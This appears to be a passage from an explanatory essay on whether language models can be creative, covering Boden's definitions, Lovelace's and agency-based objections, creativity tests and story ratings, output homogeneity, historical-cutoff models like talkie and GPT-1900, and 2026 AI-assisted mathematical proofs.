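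The rule about equal treatment matters because people also fail strange questions. When asked what you put in a toaster, many people say "toast", whereas GPT-3 said "bread". Some survey respondents even say they have had a fatal heart attack. Researchers attribute such answers to haste, boredom or joking, and ask again before deciding that the person doesn't know what "fatal" means. A model should get a second question too, but if an examiner gives it 500 attempts and keeps the best answer, the person should get the same treatment.

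## What creativity is, and whether it needs an agent

Before testing a language model for creativity, people have to decide what would count as creative. A story has no correct answer to check it against, as a question about a mayor's name does. Wide agreement on an answer, which is a good sign in a quiz, is a bad sign when the task is to invent a metaphor. Some definitions of creativity concern only the product, and a language model may meet one of these while failing those that concern the process behind the product or the kind of maker it came from.

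### New, surprising and valuable

Psychologists' standard definition of creativity concerns the product, which has to be original and effective. A teapot with its spout under its handle doesn't qualify, because it is original but not effective. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds surprise, defining a creative idea or object as one that is "new, surprising, and valuable". She thinks it is better to ask how creative an idea is, and in what way, than whether it is creative.

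"New" can mean new to the maker or new to history. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who, without having read *Macbeth*, compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl thought of it herself, so Boden credits her with psychological creativity. Historical creativity requires that nobody has had the idea before. Boden adds that the girl would deserve less credit if an adult had been encouraging her to talk in images and already mentioned knitting.

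Boden also distinguishes three ways of being creative. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as cartoonists did when they drew Ken Livingstone, a mayor of London known for keeping newts, with a newt's crest and tail. The ideas need some intelligible link, or combining them is no better than shaking marbles in a bag. The second is to explore what she calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking such as chess or the limerick. Some spaces can be exhausted, as noughts and crosses has been, but people will never run out of limericks. The third is to transform the space so that it allows ideas its rules had excluded. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new geometries.

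(Some philosophers also call everyday speech creative, because nothing in a situation dictates what a person will say, but that is a separate use of the word.)

### A time traveller's tablet

A model-written passage illustrates these distinctions. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imagine being a time traveller and describe the first thing it noticed in a new era. Given only this prompt, it described a sky of shifting colours, floating platforms, and a smell of ozone and burnt sugar. In another run, a second model first wrote it a hint telling it to focus on one object that should not exist in that era. Qwen3-8B then described a hand-carved obsidian tablet covered in hieroglyphs, with faintly pulsing strands of metal in its cracks. The traveller wonders how anyone could have made such an alloy without chemistry or smelting.

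The passage combines primitive carving with advanced metallurgy and links them through the puzzle of how the object came to exist. It also explores a familiar space, since ancient objects with impossible technology are a stock device of science fiction. It doesn't transform that space, and the general idea is certainly not historically new.

It is harder to say whether the idea was new to its maker. The hint included the example of a hand-carved wooden tablet that glowed with blue light. Qwen3-8B replaced the wood with obsidian and the light with metal, so its position resembles that of the girl whose parent has just mentioned knitting. If the maker is the pair of models, the idea came from inside the system, although either model may have taken it from training text. Albalak and colleagues measure newness by how far an answer is from the closest of 64 answers that Qwen3-8B gave without a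 hint. This shows that the tablet is unusual for the model, but not that its training text never described one, and Boden credits the girl only because she had never read *Macbeth*.

### Lovelace's objection

The oldest argument against machine creativity is that any new idea belongs to the people behind the machine. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

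Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied that Lovelace's remark described the machine she knew about and gave no reason to think that every later machine would share its limits. He added that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from something a teacher taught them. Turing also considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take people by surprise. He said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out the consequences of his own instructions. He argued that people who find this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He also answered the complaint that the surprise came from his own creative act, saying that the same would be true if a person or a book had surprised him.

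Turing's reply that machines often surprise him doesn't show that they originate anything, since a landslide can surprise people too. His remark that a person's original work may have grown from seeds planted by teaching is better, because the objector must then say what human originality has that a machine's lacks. Turing also pointed out that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea what was going on inside it. That describes the developers of language models well, since they don't write the rules that produce a given sentence.

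A modern version of Lovelace's objection, based on the training data rather than the programmer, is that models only rearrange what people have written. But Boden's first kind of creativity is rearranging familiar ideas, so this objection would disqualify poets and cartoonists too. Lovelace's objection still leaves a doubt about whether a machine can be the author of anything, however good the result.

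### The argument from agency

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Boden calls it a philosophical question, not a scientific one, whether computers could "really" be creative. The most common argument that they could not goes as follows:

1. Creating something requires intention.
2. Language models have no intentions.
3. So language models do not create anything.

*Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) calls the first premise the intentional agency condition. Its defenders usually mean a conscious intention, in which the maker represents a goal and wants to reach it. The philosopher Berys Gaut supports the condition with the example of someone who knocks over a set of paints while walking through a studio. The spilled paints make a beautiful and original picture, but the person was not creative, because the picture was pure luck. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes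 add that calling a sunset creative would seem to be nonsense. They also argue that calling people creative praises them, and that only those who are responsible for what they do deserve praise.

Gaut's story shows that an accident is not an act of creation. But the spill was unintended, and nothing about the person or the paints makes a second good picture likely. A system that made good pictures reliably, though without intending to, would share only the first of these features, so we can't conclude from the story whether it would be creating.

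The second premise depends on what an intention is. If a system has intentions whenever ascribing them explains its behaviour well enough, then a model that consistently describes Robespierre under an invented name may have one. Pearson and colleagues leave the dispute over what counts as an intention aside, because each side starts from its own definition. They note that many artists work without a clear idea of what they are making. A defender of the condition can answer that a poet may intend to write a poem without foreseeing any of its lines, which seems right.

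Another way to keep the condition is to attribute the intention to the people who write the prompt or build the model. Pearson and colleagues object that most prompts specify very little of the result, and that developers don't foresee it. This objection is convincing when somebody types "write a metaphor about time", but less so when an artist revises a prompt for days and throws away nearly everything the model produces.

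Arguments like the one about the sunset appeal to what people would say, so Pearson and colleagues examined how people actually use the word "creative". They counted the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" in Google's collection of books up to 2022. "Creative AI" rose sharply from about 2017. They also found a recent rise in a database of online news, again with data up to 2022.

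Pearson and colleagues present this evidence as suggestive, because an author may write "creative AI" to deny that any exists. The phrase is also ambiguous. It can mean AI for use in creative work, just as "creative software" doesn't imply that the software is creative. And the data end in the year that ChatGPT came out. Turing thought it absurd to settle the meaning of "think" by an opinion poll, and the same could be said of "create". But Pearson and colleagues claim only that the way people use the word challenges arguments based on usage, and they are right about that.

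### Ability instead of intention

Pearson and colleagues propose that people call something creative when they infer that it has a creative ability. They build on Peter Langland-Hassan's comparison of a trained network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. It is no accident that the notes harmonise when someone strums the guitar, even if nobody intended those particular sounds. Pearson and colleagues reply that one good result is not enough. Nobody would call a machine creative if it painted one picture and broke down, or if it painted the same picture for ever. To have a creative ability, a system must be organised so that it could produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random.

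An intention is then evidence of creativity, but not a requirement for it. Someone who announces a plan and carries it out has probably not succeeded by luck. Other evidence includes repeated success, a good explanation of the work afterwards, and changes of approach when something goes wrong. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but she planned it and solved many smaller problems in writing it, so readers can infer that she could have written another.

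This account explains the spilled paint at least as well as the agency condition does. Its drawback is that it counts evolution as creative, which Pearson and colleagues accept and Gaut would not. It also weakens the link between creativity and praise. Pearson and colleagues say that calling a model creative expresses approval of what it can do, without implying that it deserves anything. But critics who call Brontë creative mean to give her credit. The psychologist Mark Runco, who keeps the agency condition, says that AI produces only "pseudo-creativity". Even if he is right that a model deserves no credit, it does not follow that the model lacks the ability.

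Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) distinguish two kinds of creativity in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. Functionalist creativity depends only on the observable qualities of a product, and they think AI agents have it. Ontological creativity depends on the process and the maker, and they think agents still fall short of it, though less so than models on their own. An agent can assess and revise its output before answering, much as psychologists describe people doing. This matters because Boden regarded judgement as the hard part of creativity. In 2004 programs could already generate endless variations on a picture, but a person had to choose the good ones.

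According to Franceschelli and Musolesi, agents still lack intention, lasting learning, and interest in a task for its own sake. An agent may learn from an error message during a task, but its model's weights don't change. This complicates what it means for an idea to be new to its maker, because a model that keeps no record of its answers can produce the same idea repeatedly, and each time it would count as new.

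Franceschelli and Musolesi also hold that agents combine and explore but do not transform, because a language model draws its output from a probability model of human language and so stays within human limits. This argument is weak because people have used human language to describe every transformed space so far, including the new geometries, so drawing on it doesn't confine a model to the old ones. Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for models that later training has pushed away from human patterns, and they doubt that anyone can design a general test for transformation. Scientific and mathematical discoveries are a better place to look for transformation than stories.

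### Divergent-thinking tests

Psychologists often measure creative potential by testing divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas in response to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten words that differ in meaning as much as possible, and a program scores the words by their average distance in meaning.

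Haase and colleagues gave both tests to 14 models in early 2025. Each model took the word test 100 separate times, and the researchers compared the scores with those of 8,907 people. On the alternative uses test, every model did better than the average person, but very few answers reached the level of the top tenth of people. The researchers found no sign that models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months, and GPT-4 did worse than in earlier studies.

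These tests are only modest guides to creativity even in people. Haase and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which divergent thinking correlated at 0.27 with other measures of creativity, and so accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in them. The tests have further problems when they are used on models. People get points for the number of ideas they list, but Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, point out that a tester can get any number from a model by sampling again. The word test doesn't require answers to have any value, so a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well on it.

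### Stories judged blind

Asking readers to rate finished stories comes closer to the ordinary idea of creativity. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without knowing who or what wrote them, 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5. The human stories averaged 3.16 for creativity and the models' 3.27, a difference small enough to be chance. On ten other qualities, the only notable differences were in elaboration and authenticity, which the raters had been told meant a genuine and personal voice, and the models scored higher on both.

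The result shows, with some reservations, that models can match amateur writers in general readers' judgment. Each story received only about two ratings. The stories were available in English and Italian, and more than nine in ten raters were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was reading a model's prose, as with the model-written stories, which may have hidden differences in style.

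*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) set models a harder test by comparing their excerpts with those of writers from creative writing programmes and using expert as well as lay judges. Experts mostly preferred the human excerpts when the models had only instructions and examples to work from. After the models had further training on books, experts' preferences on writing quality shifted towards them by about 45 percentage points, compared with 13 points among lay judges. One likely reason is that the training removed the clichés and ornate phrases that experts had used to recognise machine prose.

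Readers' opinions of AI may affect how they rate a story less than one would expect. *Know Your Author* (2026) told some readers that a story was by a person, told others that it was by an AI, and told a third group nothing. Average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, and did not differ significantly. People can evidently enjoy a story without deciding whether its author had intentions. That fits a definition of creativity based on the product, but it doesn't refute the view that creativity requires an agent, because nobody asked these readers whether the author had created anything.

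Models' stories also have habits that show up only when someone compares many of them. *StoryScope* (2026) found that AI stories state their themes more openly than human ones and keep to a single plot with fewer loose ends. Smells, such as the time traveller's ozone and burnt sugar, appear in 82 per cent of the AI stories. The passage about the tablet ends by explaining that the object "shatters my understanding of its era's capabilities", though most readers would already have gathered this. Such an ending is a small fault in one story, but its repetition across hundreds suggests a formula.

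### Eighty per cent rivers

Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued that this sameness extends across models from different companies. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two groups, describing time as either a river or a weaver. Across a wider range of open questions, the average similarity between different models' answers was between 71 and 82 per cent, measured by comparing vectors that represent each answer's meaning rather than by counting shared words.

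Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models and 750 answers. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, sculptors in 18.4 per cent, pickpockets in 16.4 per cent and weavers in 13.6 per cent. (The figures add up to more than 100 because some answers offered several metaphors.) To summarise such results, they calculated an effective number of ideas:

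effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that use idea i. If two ideas are equally common, the effective number is 2. If one accounts for 90% of the answers and the other for 10%, it is about 1.4. Among the answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, which is less variety than two equally common ideas would give, even though many rare ideas also occurred.

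Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the answers are concentrated, but they object to how Jiang and colleagues measured this. Two answers to the same question will resemble each other because they are about the same thing. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8, the similarity threshold for counting answers as the same. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Most importantly, nobody had asked people the same questions, and many people would surely also say that time is a river.

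Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers from models just by changing the instructions. *IDEAFix* (2026) also found that prompts could make a model's individual ideas rarer, but the ideas of different models still resembled one another and leaned strongly towards digital technology. Tan and colleagues found that variety stayed about the same or fell as models became larger or more recent in the families they compared. They measured variety by sampling ten possible next steps at each stage of a solution, grouping those with the same meaning, and calculating how evenly the model spread its probability over the groups.

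### One good answer and a varied body of work

Readers who know what came before a poem can tell from the poem alone whether it is creative in Boden's sense. The poem is much weaker evidence about whatever produced it, because a model may have reproduced an existing poem, or someone may have picked this one out of 500 attempts. If creativity is an ability, a run of good results that differ from one another is better evidence of it.

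Similar answers across conversations, however, don't show that any one answer is bad. Asking a model for a metaphor in 50 separate conversations is like asking a person who forgets the question each time. That person might say "river" every time, yet give 50 different metaphors if asked for them all at once. The repetition matters more for society than for judging a single answer, because one writer's favourite image reaches that writer's readers, while a popular model gives the same image to millions of people.

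Variety alone isn't enough for creativity, since random strings of letters are extremely varied. Albalak and colleagues therefore call an answer creative if it is good and differs from the model's usual answers. They call a system creative if it reliably produces creative answers that also differ from one another.

They think that ordinary training works against this. A model that gets a reward for an original answer becomes more likely to repeat it, and it is then no longer original. In their alternative, creative priming, the model that writes the answers stays unchanged. Training applies only to a second model, which writes a fresh hint for each question and gets a higher reward when the resulting answers are good, unusual and varied. They compared this with two methods that train the answering model directly. Each system answered 100 open-ended prompts 64 times, and a program grouped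 answers that said essentially the same thing:

| Method | Distinct answers out of 64 | Distinct answers that were also good and unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training, rewarding distance from the other answers | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| Direct training, rewarding answers that few others matched in meaning | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | 45.3 | 22.8 |

The first method produced more distinct answers than the second, but most of them failed the test for quality or unusualness, so counting only distinct answers would have wrongly ranked the first method higher. The hints also worked on models that weren't involved in the training. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 64 answers to a prompt fell into 2.8 groups on average when it answered directly, and 28.5 with the hints. Since the hints didn't change the model's weights, it must already have been able to produce many more ideas than appeared in its direct answers.

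### Scoring by machine

Asking people to rate thousands of answers every time a model changes is impractical, so researchers often use a program instead. Some programs measure variety fairly well. On 50 practical problems, Tan and colleagues' measure scored 0.56 for agreement with human judgements about which model had the broader range of ideas, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Simple counts of different words scored at most 0.37.

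Programs are much worse at scoring the creativity of a single story. Tutone and colleagues compared their readers' ratings with seven automatic measures, and nearly all the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. One measure, the Creativity Index, checks how much of a text consists of word sequences already on the web. Its correlation with readers' ratings of creativity was 0.07. This isn't very surprising, because the index measures only whether the wording is new, so gibberish would get a perfect score. Readers also tended to give slightly higher ratings to stories whose words a language model could predict more easily, so unpredictable wording is a poor measure of surprise.

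The researchers also had a language model, Llama 3.3, rate the stories from 1 to 5 using the same definitions as the readers. It gave all 100 model-written stories a 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90. For the human stories, its creativity ratings had a correlation of only 0.23 with the readers' ratings, and its surprise ratings had a correlation of 0.01. Its creativity ratings correlated most strongly with its ratings for elaboration, whereas the readers' correlated most strongly with their ratings for novelty, surprise and value.

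Some of this disagreement may arise because each story had only about two reader ratings, which makes the averages too unreliable for any measure to match closely. That doesn't explain the judge's unbroken run of fives, which makes it useless for telling one model's story from another's. Only one judge model was tested, and others may do better.

Albalak and colleagues also used a language model to judge which answers were good. It was a different model with separate criteria for each prompt, and its average scores for the three trained systems ranged from 77 to 88 out of 100, so it did distinguish between them. A general preference for machine prose would also matter less when all the answers come from machines. But the same judge gave the time traveller's tablet, including its last sentence, 100 out of 100. Having people rate even a sample of the answers would show whether they, too, find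 more good ideas among those that creative priming produced.

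## Scientific and mathematical discovery as a test

If a model answers a question that nobody had answered before, it can't have found the answer in its training data. A model that relied on remembered answers would almost never prove a new theorem, so a new proof is very strong evidence that the model does more than remember answers.

A discovery may still have other explanations. Someone may have put the decisive hint in the prompt, the answer may have needed only two published results that nobody had combined, or a program may have tried millions of candidates while a checker rejected the failures. How much a discovery proves therefore depends on what people already knew, who chose the question and how anyone recognised the right answer.

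### Asking for relativity

One test is to train a model only on text from before a famous discovery and see whether it makes the discovery again. In IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), the transcript of a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science that February, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggests giving a system a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis calls this a true test of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He says that AI systems in early 2026 could not pass it.

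The Einstein Test is a more detailed proposal. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it, and the developers train their system on nothing else. The examiners then describe the problems that puzzled scientists at the time. If the system asks for an experiment, they supply the result, provided that people could have run it at the time. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

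Examiners who know the answer can easily give some of it away. One suggested task for special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had measured this effect in 1905. It is one of the theory's most startling predictions, so an examiner who asks about it has already revealed that time can pass at different rates.

Hassabis's date has a similar problem. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall feels no gravity, which he later called the happiest thought of his life. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, published the idea, and used it in 1911 to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything written up to 1911, in every language, would have both papers in its training data. It would not have to discover the link between gravity and acceleration, but it would still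 have to find the mathematics of curved spacetime, which took Einstein four more years.

### A model of nineteenth-century physics

Michael Hla's GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion weights, is an attempt at something like this for the physics of the early twentieth century. According to the description published with one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the base model learned from 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, and then from physics texts and physics questions with answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain.

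The photoelectric effect is one of these observations. Light can knock electrons out of a metal, but below a certain frequency it knocks out none, however bright it is. This would not happen if light were simply a wave, and in 1905 it led Einstein to propose that light comes in packets of energy. The model has to explain why the older physics fails here and in similar cases involving radioactive decay and the light that hot objects give off.

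This version scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and a later one did better. The description doesn't include the scoring criteria, so we can't tell from the score alone how close the model came to quantum theory. The score is also the highest the model reached during training, so it probably overstates the model's ability a little, as the best of several exam results would.

Much of the credit for even a perfect score would belong to the examiner. Suppose physicists in 1900 had a thousand well-established results to think about. Pointing to the one that matters supplies log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. Saying that existing theory cannot explain it is another large hint, because most anomalies turn out to have ordinary explanations. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, looked for another planet and found Neptune. They tried the same approach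 with Mercury and named the missing planet Vulcan, but it did not exist. In 1900 nobody knew whether Mercury's orbit had an ordinary explanation or required a new theory, which turned out to be general relativity.

Rewards can leak even more information. If a grader prefers answers that resemble modern physics, then modern physics influences the model's weights even if the model never trains on a modern book.

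### Keeping the future out

Text from after the cutoff can also get into the training data, which researchers call leakage. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They filtered the text for anachronisms, but some got through. An early version could name the US president in 1936 and list laws he had signed, and the released version can give some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

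Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the scanned books. Training a model to answer questions is another source of leakage, because modern people or models usually write the example answers. Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Levine and colleagues had a modern Claude model judge their model's replies, and after this training one early version replied in numbered lists.

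To check whether models kept to their cutoffs, Luo and colleagues measured how much descriptions of historical events surprise each model. Levine and colleagues had already made similar measurements for a different purpose, to study how well talkie anticipates the future. Luo and colleagues' formula is:

surprise = L / (ln 2 × B)

Here L is the model's total loss on the description, using natural logarithms, and B is the description's length in bytes, which is about the number of characters. A description of 100 characters with a total loss of 104 has a surprise of 104 / (0.693 × 100), or about 1.5 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows comparison between models that split text differently.

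If the cutoff has worked, surprise should rise for events after it. Talkie's did, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s. For a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, it stayed about level from the eighteenth century to the present. But an average over hundreds of events can hide a few leaks, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain 1,744 events and say when they happened. A modern model then judged the answers. The table shows how often an answer contained correct information that was not in the question, whether or not the year was right:

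| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (chat version) | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (best version at giving dates) | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (chat version) | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low figures in the last column are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem. TypewriterLM could explain only one in five of the events it should have learned about, so it would probably fail to reveal most of the later events that had leaked in. Luo and colleagues traced two of its leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that their filter had dated by the year the series began. A single physics journal misdated this way could spoil a test about relativity.

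### What failure shows in a small model

So far, models with early cutoffs are too weak for their failures to mean much. Luo and colleagues gave several of them difficult school science questions, on which guessing gets about 25 per cent right. GPT-1900's base model scored 23.9 per cent, TypewriterLM 27.9 per cent and talkie 35.6 per cent. Unfamiliar modern English may partly explain these low scores. When the researchers rewrote a different test, about everyday activities, in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent and a modern model's fell from 66 to 54. But a model that does about as well as guessing on school science will not invent general relativity, whether or not better language models could, so its failure is hardly evidence either way.

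A better experiment would include a control, such as the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues trained on text from the web, with the same design and amount of computation as talkie. If the twin can't follow a derivation in relativity even with textbooks in its training data, then talkie's failure to invent the theory is a matter of size. The failure would be more interesting if the twin could follow the derivation easily, because size would then be a less likely explanation.

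The limited supply of old text will continue to restrict the size of these models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. For some time, then, failing the Einstein Test would be very weak evidence that language models can't make discoveries, because the model may have been too small. Passing it would still be strong evidence that they can.

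Levine and colleagues do report one small success. They showed models trained on text from before 1931 a few short programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991, and asked for new ones. In one problem, the models were given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. A vintage model got this right by copying the original and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, and it may. However, each model had 100 chances at each problem, and a model that tends to copy its examples with small changes might produce the minus sign by chance. Asking a model to undo several operations in reverse order would be a better test.

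### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Open problems in mathematics have no published solutions that could leak into a model's training data, and a computer can often check the answer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63 per cent of these problems completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

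For 42 per cent of the problems, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. (机器之心's Chinese guide to the release, *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), gives the share with Lean proofs as about 60 per cent, perhaps because it includes partial ones.) A Lean check is much stricter than asking another model whether an argument looks right. But *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that people still have to make sure the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

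The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 per cent. The failures do little to weaken the successes, because nobody finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture by chance. A bigger drawback is that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check how much help the other prompts contained. Leech and colleagues estimate that a result took about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly between $100 and $1,000.

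Able people had worked hard on these problems. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, Häggström (2026) lists solutions to several questions he had tried and failed to answer in the 1990s and early 2000s. The questions were in percolation theory, the study of how liquids or connections spread through random networks. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' comments from the following days, Xiaolei Wu wrote that the list included almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory. He had tried one of them many times with ChatGPT without success, so his results with the public model poorly predicted what a newer one could do.

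One of the manuscripts proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the number of primes below any given number with the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on a vertical line at 1/2. The further right of that line a zero lies, the further the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros lie to the right of 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros beyond any vertical line to the left of 1.

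There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring smaller factors, a limit of 7/8 means the estimate could be off by about (10²⁴)^(7/8), or 10²¹, while the full hypothesis would limit the error to about (10²⁴)^(1/2), or 10¹². The October result was a breakthrough, but it left most of the gap to the full hypothesis open.

Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis six weeks later. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written. The proof is less clear evidence of what a model can do alone than the October release, because Alpöge is an expert and took part throughout. By his account, reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one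 where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The discovery belongs to both of them, and the published account doesn't settle how to divide the credit.

Individual successes might be misleading, so it helps to count how many problems have been solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

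Among the top 300 problems in the same analysis, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and about a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues also got about a fifth for OpenAI's release (78 of 372). These figures count against the common suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Refuting a claim about all numbers can take less insight than proving it, because a program may need only to try many numbers until one fails. But some counterexamples take great ingenuity to build, so even a higher share would not have proved the suspicion right.

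### A new code for an old conjecture

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows what can be new in a result like this. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about a colouring puzzle. Every point in a network must get one of a fixed set of colours, and every link between two points has a rule that pairs off their colours. For example, red at one end may require green at the other, and blue may require red. A colouring that satisfies all the rules is easy to find if one exists, because the colour of one point determines the colour of every point connected to it. If the first colour tried leads to a contradiction, the solver can start again with another.

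A few bad rules make this method fail. Nearly all experts assume that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution. If they are right, the conjecture implies that, with enough colours, no fast method can always tell puzzles in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which at most 1 per cent can. It also implies that for many practical problems, such as splitting a network in two so as to cut as many links as possible, no fast method can guarantee an approximate answer even slightly better than today's best methods do.

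Mathematicians in this area often start a proof from a problem that is known to be hard and translate it into a puzzle of the required kind. To do this, they write each colour as a long string of symbols, using a code that lets someone detect a fake string by reading very little of it. In the standard "long code", the string lists the answers to every possible yes-or-no question about the colour, such as "Is it red or blue?" With 10 colours there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such questions. A noise test compares the answers to two questions that differ for only a few colours. The two answers nearly always agree in a genuine string but disagree more often in many fakes.

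Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, read the model's version on the night of its release. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her messages to Aaronson, in which she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively, that is neither the long code nor a well-known shorter one. She called it "alien craziness". She still suspects that there is a proof using a more natural code, so the model's choice was evidently not the one an expert would have tried first.

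### Whether models can form hypotheses

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that proving conjectures does not involve the kind of thinking that led to relativity. He draws on the philosopher Charles Peirce, who divided reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, and induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction comes up with an explanation for something surprising, as when someone finds the kitchen floor wet and guesses that the washing machine has leaked. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, grants that language models are good at induction and rapidly mastering deduction, but holds that they are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that scientific invention requires.

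His example is general relativity, and his argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Einstein did not get the theory by induction, because the data gave him almost no reason to doubt Newton. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that objects fall at the same rate whatever their mass, and most astronomers blamed Mercury's orbit on the planet Vulcan.
2. He did not get its axioms by deduction, because axioms are where deduction starts.
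3. He got them by imagining a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. This drew on the remembered feeling of weight.
4. A language model has never felt anything fall, so it can't make such a leap.

The first step is convincing, because a system that learns only by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to reduce. But Zahavy himself says that Einstein was motivated by a clash between Newton's theory of gravity and the newer physics of electric and magnetic fields, and that a model might find such a clash by searching the literature. Developers can also reward a model for removing contradictions, which would give it something to improve even when its predictions are accurate.

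The last two steps are much weaker. The facts Einstein used in the thought experiment are all in books, including that dropped objects fall together and that an accelerating floor pushes upwards. Whether putting them together requires a body is the point in dispute, and Zahavy's evidence that it does is the history of one man's discovery, not an experiment on a model. He suggests that models could get the missing experience from simulated worlds in which they can act. If such experience proved necessary, that would count against systems trained only on text, but many current systems are also trained on other kinds of data.

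He limits the claim about physical experience to the physical sciences, but he thinks mathematics needs a leap too. The new code looks like such a leap, because nobody can get it directly from the statement of the conjecture. The model had to guess that such a code might exist and then show that it worked. Much of mathematics proceeds by guesses of this kind, although finished proofs contain only deductions.

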